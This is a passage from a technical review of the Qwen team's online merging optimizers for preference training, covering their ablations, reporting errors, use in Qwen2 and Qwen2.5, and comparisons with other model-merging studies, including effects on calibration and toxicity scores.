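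At α = 10⁻⁴, the model got the lowest possible MT-Bench score. Between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, lowering α raised the MT-Bench score but lowered the benchmark average by 2.6 points, a trade-off much like that of β. With the best values of α, OnDARE still compares well with AdamW, which averaged 41.8 on the benchmarks and scored 4.59 on MT-Bench. At α = 10⁻⁶, OnDARE scored 0.17 higher than AdamW on MT-Bench and 0.2 points lower on the benchmarks.

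The paper's text doesn't match this table. The text puts the best benchmark average at α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the table shows 40.1 there and has its best average at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The text also says MT-Bench scores rise with α because the regularization is weaker, but in the table they fall as α rises, and elsewhere the paper describes a larger α as stronger regularization. The passage probably describes the effect of lowering α.

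None of these rows matches OnDARE's main result of 42.3 and 4.83 on the same model, so that run must have used different settings or benefited from chance. Lu and colleagues' script sets α to 10⁻⁷, which gave a benchmark average 2.6 points below AdamW's here, but the script is for the 7B model.

The last row also gives evidence about the missing rescaling. A policy that barely changed would have kept the reference model's scores of 41.8 and 4.37. This policy's scores were quite different, so the updates in this experiment must have been much larger than the formula implies for p = 0.01 and 950 steps.

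### Varying the reserve rate and the merging interval

On the same model, the team lowered p from 1 to 10⁻⁵. Below 5 × 10⁻⁴, where training stopped being robust, OnTIES degraded more than OnDARE. Lu and colleagues attribute this to OnTIES's bias from always keeping the largest entries, whereas they consider OnDARE's random choice unbiased. Strictly, random dropping is unbiased only with DARE's rescaling, which the online version omits.

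The Qwen team also tested merging every K steps, with K set to 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200. As K grew, MT-Bench scores fell towards AdamW's, while the benchmark average declined less. They conclude that frequent merging matters more for gaining reward than for preventing forgetting.

The experiment can't establish this, because a larger K at a fixed α also adds less τ_r in total and leaves more of the training to ordinary Adam updates. The method becomes almost the same as AdamW, so one would expect similar results. Raising α in proportion to K would at least keep the total τ_r added constant.

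### Other preference losses

The team repeated the comparison on the 7B model with IPO and KTO, two alternatives to DPO. IPO is a related method designed to reduce overfitting to the preference pairs, and KTO learns from single responses labeled good or bad.

| | Benchmark average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| IPO with AdamW | 58.1 | 7.06 |
| IPO with OnDARE | 57.0 | 7.09 |
| IPO with OnTIES | 57.3 | 7.34 |
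| KTO with AdamW | 58.3 | 7.18 |
| KTO with OnDARE | 58.6 | 7.46 |
| KTO with OnTIES | 59.3 | 7.42 |

With KTO, both optimizers improved both scores. With IPO, both lowered the benchmark average relative to AdamW. OnDARE's average fell slightly below the reference model's 57.3, so it caused a loss of abilities where AdamW had produced a gain. OnDARE's MT-Bench gain of 0.03 is smaller than the judge noise. How much the optimizers help depends on the preference loss.

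### How much τ_r adds

ChildTuning, the random-dropping method of Xu and colleagues, is the closest available control for the effect of merging. The team ran it with the same drop rates as the online optimizers.

The paper's main table contains an error that makes ChildTuning look much better than it was. In the row for the 7B model, an extra number after the mathematics score pushes the later entries one column to the right. As a result, the benchmark average appears to improve by 2.5 points over AdamW, more than twice OnDARE's gain. The appendix shows that the average fell by 0.1 and that 2.5 is the figure for code-switching.

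By the correct figures, OnDARE beat ChildTuning by 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1 points on the benchmark average and by 0.21, 0.23 and 0.05 on MT-Bench. ChildTuning was close to AdamW on most measures. Random dropping alone therefore doesn't seem to explain OnDARE's results on the Qwen models.

The benefit of τ_r is more doubtful on LLaMA. ChildTuning scored 49.2 on code-switching, higher than OnDARE's 48.0, so the largest part of OnDARE's gain over AdamW was possible without τ_r. The two methods differ by 0.05 on MT-Bench, which is within the noise. The paper's two tables disagree on AlpacaEval, with OnDARE ahead by 0.62 in one and behind by 0.11 in the other.

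The test of α is more direct evidence because it uses only one optimizer. Raising α from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ improved the benchmark average by 2.6 points, which suggests that τ_r helps preserve abilities. But ChildTuning reached 42.1 on the same model without τ_r. It is also hard to see how the larger α could have had this effect, because it adds so little of τ_r in total.

Even a clear benefit from the added term wouldn't prove that the SFT direction caused it, because adding any small, constant vector to the weights might have a similar effect. The team could have checked this by shuffling the entries of τ_r within each layer, which would keep their sizes but destroy the information from SFT.

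## Use in released models and evidence from other merging studies

### Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

The Qwen team soon used the optimizer in its released models. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of preference training for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The first applies DPO to a stored set of preference pairs. In the second, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model selects the best and the worst, and the team runs DPO on those pairs. Yang and colleagues write that they used the online merging optimizer to reduce the alignment tax. This comes after their account of the second stage, and it isn't clear whether it also applies to the first. They don't give p or α, or say whether they used OnDARE or OnTIES.

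Their benchmark tables compare the finished models with earlier Qwen models and other developers' models, but not with the SFT versions or versions trained using AdamW. Qwen2-72B's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 84.2 as a base model to 82.3 as a finished chat model, while its score on the mathematics test MATH rose from 51.1 to 69.0. Either change could come from SFT, preference training or different prompting, so the scores don't show whether there was an alignment tax or whether the optimizer reduced it.

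For Qwen2.5, the next generation, the team used the optimizer for one pass through about 150,000 preference pairs at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025). These pairs were unlike those in UltraFeedback. They covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and logical reasoning, and the SFT model wrote the responses. Responses that passed checks, such as running the code or matching a known answer, were labeled preferred, and those that failed were labeled rejected. This training directly rewards several of the abilities in the Qwen team's benchmark average, so it should be less likely to harm them than training on general preferences.

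A second stage used a reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* does not name the optimizer used in that stage.

Neither report compares the optimizer with an ordinary one. Its adoption shows that the team found it usable, apparently at a much larger scale than in the original experiments, since neither report mentions an exception for the largest models. For a model with 72 billion parameters, τ_r alone takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. The optimizer paper's six authors all co-wrote the Qwen2 report, so the adoption isn't an independent endorsement.

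### Later Qwen models

It is unclear whether the team kept the optimizer after Qwen2.5. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training after pretraining for the largest Qwen3 models. The second stage used GRPO on 3,995 problems whose answers a program could check. Smaller Qwen3 models learned mainly by distillation from larger ones, which took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training.

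*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes this distillation in two phases. The smaller model first trains on the larger model's responses, then writes its own responses and adjusts its probabilities to match the larger model's. The team combined distillation with SAPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, for the image-reading models in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

A developer's use of GRPO or SAPO doesn't show whether they also used online merging, which can work with any loss. However, Lu and colleagues tested their optimizers only with DPO, IPO and KTO, and their results may not carry over to newer methods such as GRPO and SAPO.

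### How other merging methods differ

No outside team appears to have published a test of OnDARE or OnTIES. The other evidence comes from methods that merge at different times or merge different models.

Google DeepMind's WARP (2024) keeps a running average of the policy's weights during reinforcement learning and uses it as the reference model. It then merges several separately trained policies and moves the result part of the way back towards the model they started from. ExPO (2024) instead extends the change from the SFT model to the aligned model, to gain more reward without more training.

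In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models with their instruct (chat) versions. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) merged policies from successive rounds of DPO. *Command A* (2025) describes another released model built by merging separately trained expert models.

| Method | When it merges | What it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Online merging | At every training step | The latest update and τ_r |
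| WARP | During and after reinforcement learning | Successive versions of a policy, then several policies, then their starting model |
| Fu and Xue | Between rounds of DPO | Policies from the rounds so far |
| Lin and colleagues | After training | The SFT and RLHF models |
| ExPO | After training | The SFT and aligned models, by extrapolation |
| Hu and colleagues | After training | The base and instruct models |
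| *Command A* | After training the experts | Several expert models |

Only online merging adds a fixed vector to each update. The other methods combine complete models, so they test the general idea of combining parameters but not the Qwen team's update rule.

### Merging the base and instruct models

Hu and colleagues measured calibration as well as accuracy. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

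The team merged the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3, varying the instruct model's share, λ. Most of the main results use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but linear merges gave similar results. The table below shows linear merges for Gemma-3-12B and extrapolations beyond the instruct model. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the MATH column covers only that test's hardest problems.

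| λ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 44.0 | 0.27 | 46.4 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 75.1 | 55.9 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| 1.1 | 38.4 | 0.55 | 75.4 | 55.1 |
| 1.5 | 29.5 | 0.61 | 58.8 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 0.67 | 10.3 | 0.6 |

Of the nine linear merges, the seven with λ from 0.1 to 0.7 scored higher than both parent models on MMLU-Pro. At λ = 0.5, the calibration error was half that of the instruct model.

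Lu and colleagues argued for merging during training partly because a merge of finished models rarely beats both parents. Merges that do so are common on MMLU-Pro, which weakens this part of their case.

But their argument concerned both abilities and preference scores, and the trade-off reappears when several measures are considered together. At λ = 0.5, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a simple default, Gemma-3-12B lost 31 points on the instruction-following test IFEval. At 0.9 it lost only two, but it no longer beat the base model on MMLU-Pro. The study didn't use a benchmark like MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, so it doesn't show how much preference reward the merges lost.

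Other models lost more. When the base model made up 10% of a spherical merge, Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score fell from 71.4 to 56.8 and its MATH score from 49.0 to 35.8. These drops are surprisingly steep for such a small change in the weights, and differences in prompting could explain part of them. A base model hasn't been through SFT, so merging it back in undoes more training than merging in an SFT model would. Merging an SFT model with its RLHF version might therefore cause smaller losses.

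Model size may also matter. For Gemma-3, the best merge's gain over the instruct model on MMLU-Pro grew from about one point at 4 billion parameters to more than four at 12 and 27 billion. Hu and colleagues conclude that merging works better in larger models. The Qwen2.5 results fit this pattern less well, with the 3B model gaining 5.1 points and the 7B model only 2.8.

*Command A* also reports that merging was very stable at 111 billion parameters. A plain linear merge scored only 1.8% below the expert models on average, with coding the least well preserved. The Qwen team compared online and offline merging only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and offline merging might be a stronger competitor on larger ones.

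### What the Qwen2.5 results add

The Qwen team trained Qwen2.5 partly with the online merging optimizer, so the measurements by Hu and colleagues are also the closest thing to outside evidence on its effects. On MMLU-Pro, calibration error rose from 0.06 in the 7B base model to 0.45 in the instruct model, and from 0.04 to 0.47 in the 3B models. The optimizer therefore didn't prevent a severe loss of calibration. It also left room for improvement in accuracy, since an offline merge raised the 7B instruct model's score from 43.1 to 45.8.

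This is weak evidence against the optimizer, because the loss might have been larger without it, and there is no version of Qwen2.5 trained that way to compare. SFT or the GRPO stage could also have caused much of the loss. If SFT did, adding more of τ_r would probably not help.

### Extrapolation and the size of the τ_r push

The extrapolated models in the table matter for online merging because adding τ_r pushes the policy in a similar direction, from the base model past the SFT model. Increasing Gemma-3-12B's change from its base by 10% cost between half a point and two points on each of five benchmarks. Doubling the change ruined the model. (This doesn't contradict ExPO, which extends the change made by preference training alone.)

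These figures allow a rough check on the Qwen team's test of α. The 1.8B model's collapse at α = 10⁻⁴ is plausible if training took about 15,000 steps, as the released script implies, but not if it took only 950 steps. At α = 10⁻⁵, the longer run would add at most 15% of τ_r, which is consistent with the small loss Lu and colleagues found.

The fit is poorer at intermediate values of α. At α = 5 × 10⁻⁵ the total would be 75%, but the benchmark average fell by less than five points, a smaller drop than Gemma's at a similar distance. Differences between the models could explain some of this, as could the policy partly correcting for the push as it trains. Still, the comparison is another sign that the experiments used many more steps, or a stronger push, than the paper's formula and batch size suggest.

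### Merging between rounds of DPO

Fu and Xue merge during preference training, though much less often than the Qwen team. They work with iterative DPO, in which the policy from one round writes the responses for the next. That policy normally becomes the next reference model too, so its errors can carry over. Fu and Xue replace it with a weighted average of the policies so far:

θ_ref = Σ w_t θ^(t)

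Here θ^(t) is the policy after round t, and the weights w_t add up to one. The team learns these weights from the preference data while keeping the policies frozen. An extra term in the loss penalizes putting too much weight on a single policy.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and three rounds of training, with 10% of the preference labels deliberately reversed. GPT-4.1-nano judged whether each policy's responses beat the SFT model's. Ordinary iterative DPO reached a win rate of 61.5% in the second round but fell to 59.7% in the third. The third-round win rate was 68.4% with the merged reference model and 63.7% with a simple average of the policies.

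The method is meant to limit the damage from wrong labels, but it helped even when the team reversed no labels, raising the third-round win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%. When the team reversed half the labels, the labels carried no information, and both methods ended up at about 50%.

The new method's lead over other remedies is less secure. rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, had a win rate of 65.9%. The new method's win rate ranged from 63.0% to 68.4% depending on the strength of the extra term, so it beat rDPO only at some settings.

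These results support the broader idea that merging during preference training can increase reward. They aren't evidence about the alignment tax, because Fu and Xue didn't test abilities such as mathematics or coding. Their method also leaves out τ_r, and they didn't compare it with online merging.

### Problems that average scores can hide

In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found that merging could cause localized text degeneration even when overall performance seemed to improve. Degeneration usually means that text becomes repetitive or incoherent. They studied sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using both interpolation and extrapolation to steer them towards human preferences. They merged the models with task arithmetic (adding scaled task vectors), TIES, and a combination of DARE and TIES.

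OnTIES and OnDARE borrow from the same methods, so they could have the same problem. But they keep training after each merge, which might repair or prevent such faults. Lu and colleagues tested for one local fault, code-switching, but an average benchmark score could miss others. Checking responses for repeated or garbled passages would be a more direct test.

Testing one ability at a time can also make merging look better than it is. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that the gains from many methods shrink or disappear when a task requires a combination of abilities that none of the original models had shown. Most of the Qwen team's 12 benchmarks focus on a single ability.

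*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit et al., 2026) also gives reason to doubt how much the more elaborate merging rules add. It compared six methods on four language models, and most of the methods designed to reduce interference did not notably improve on the base model. However, these merges combined varied and potentially conflicting versions of a model, which is harder than merging an SFT model with a policy trained from it.

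Merging may also make models less safe. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text on which higher scores are safer, Hu and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 86.4 for the instruct model to 58.2 at λ = 0.9 and 43.3 at λ = 0.5, with the last score about the same as the base model's. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at λ = 0.9. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, changed much less.

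Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is always at least as safe as its base model, which is already public. Their results don't fully support this, because every Qwen2.5-7B merge scored slightly below the base model's 60.3 on ToxiGen.

Online merging may avoid this loss because it doesn't mix the base model back in. But preference training often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and online merging alters every update in that training. Lu and colleagues included no safety benchmark, so whether these changes weaken refusals remains untested.
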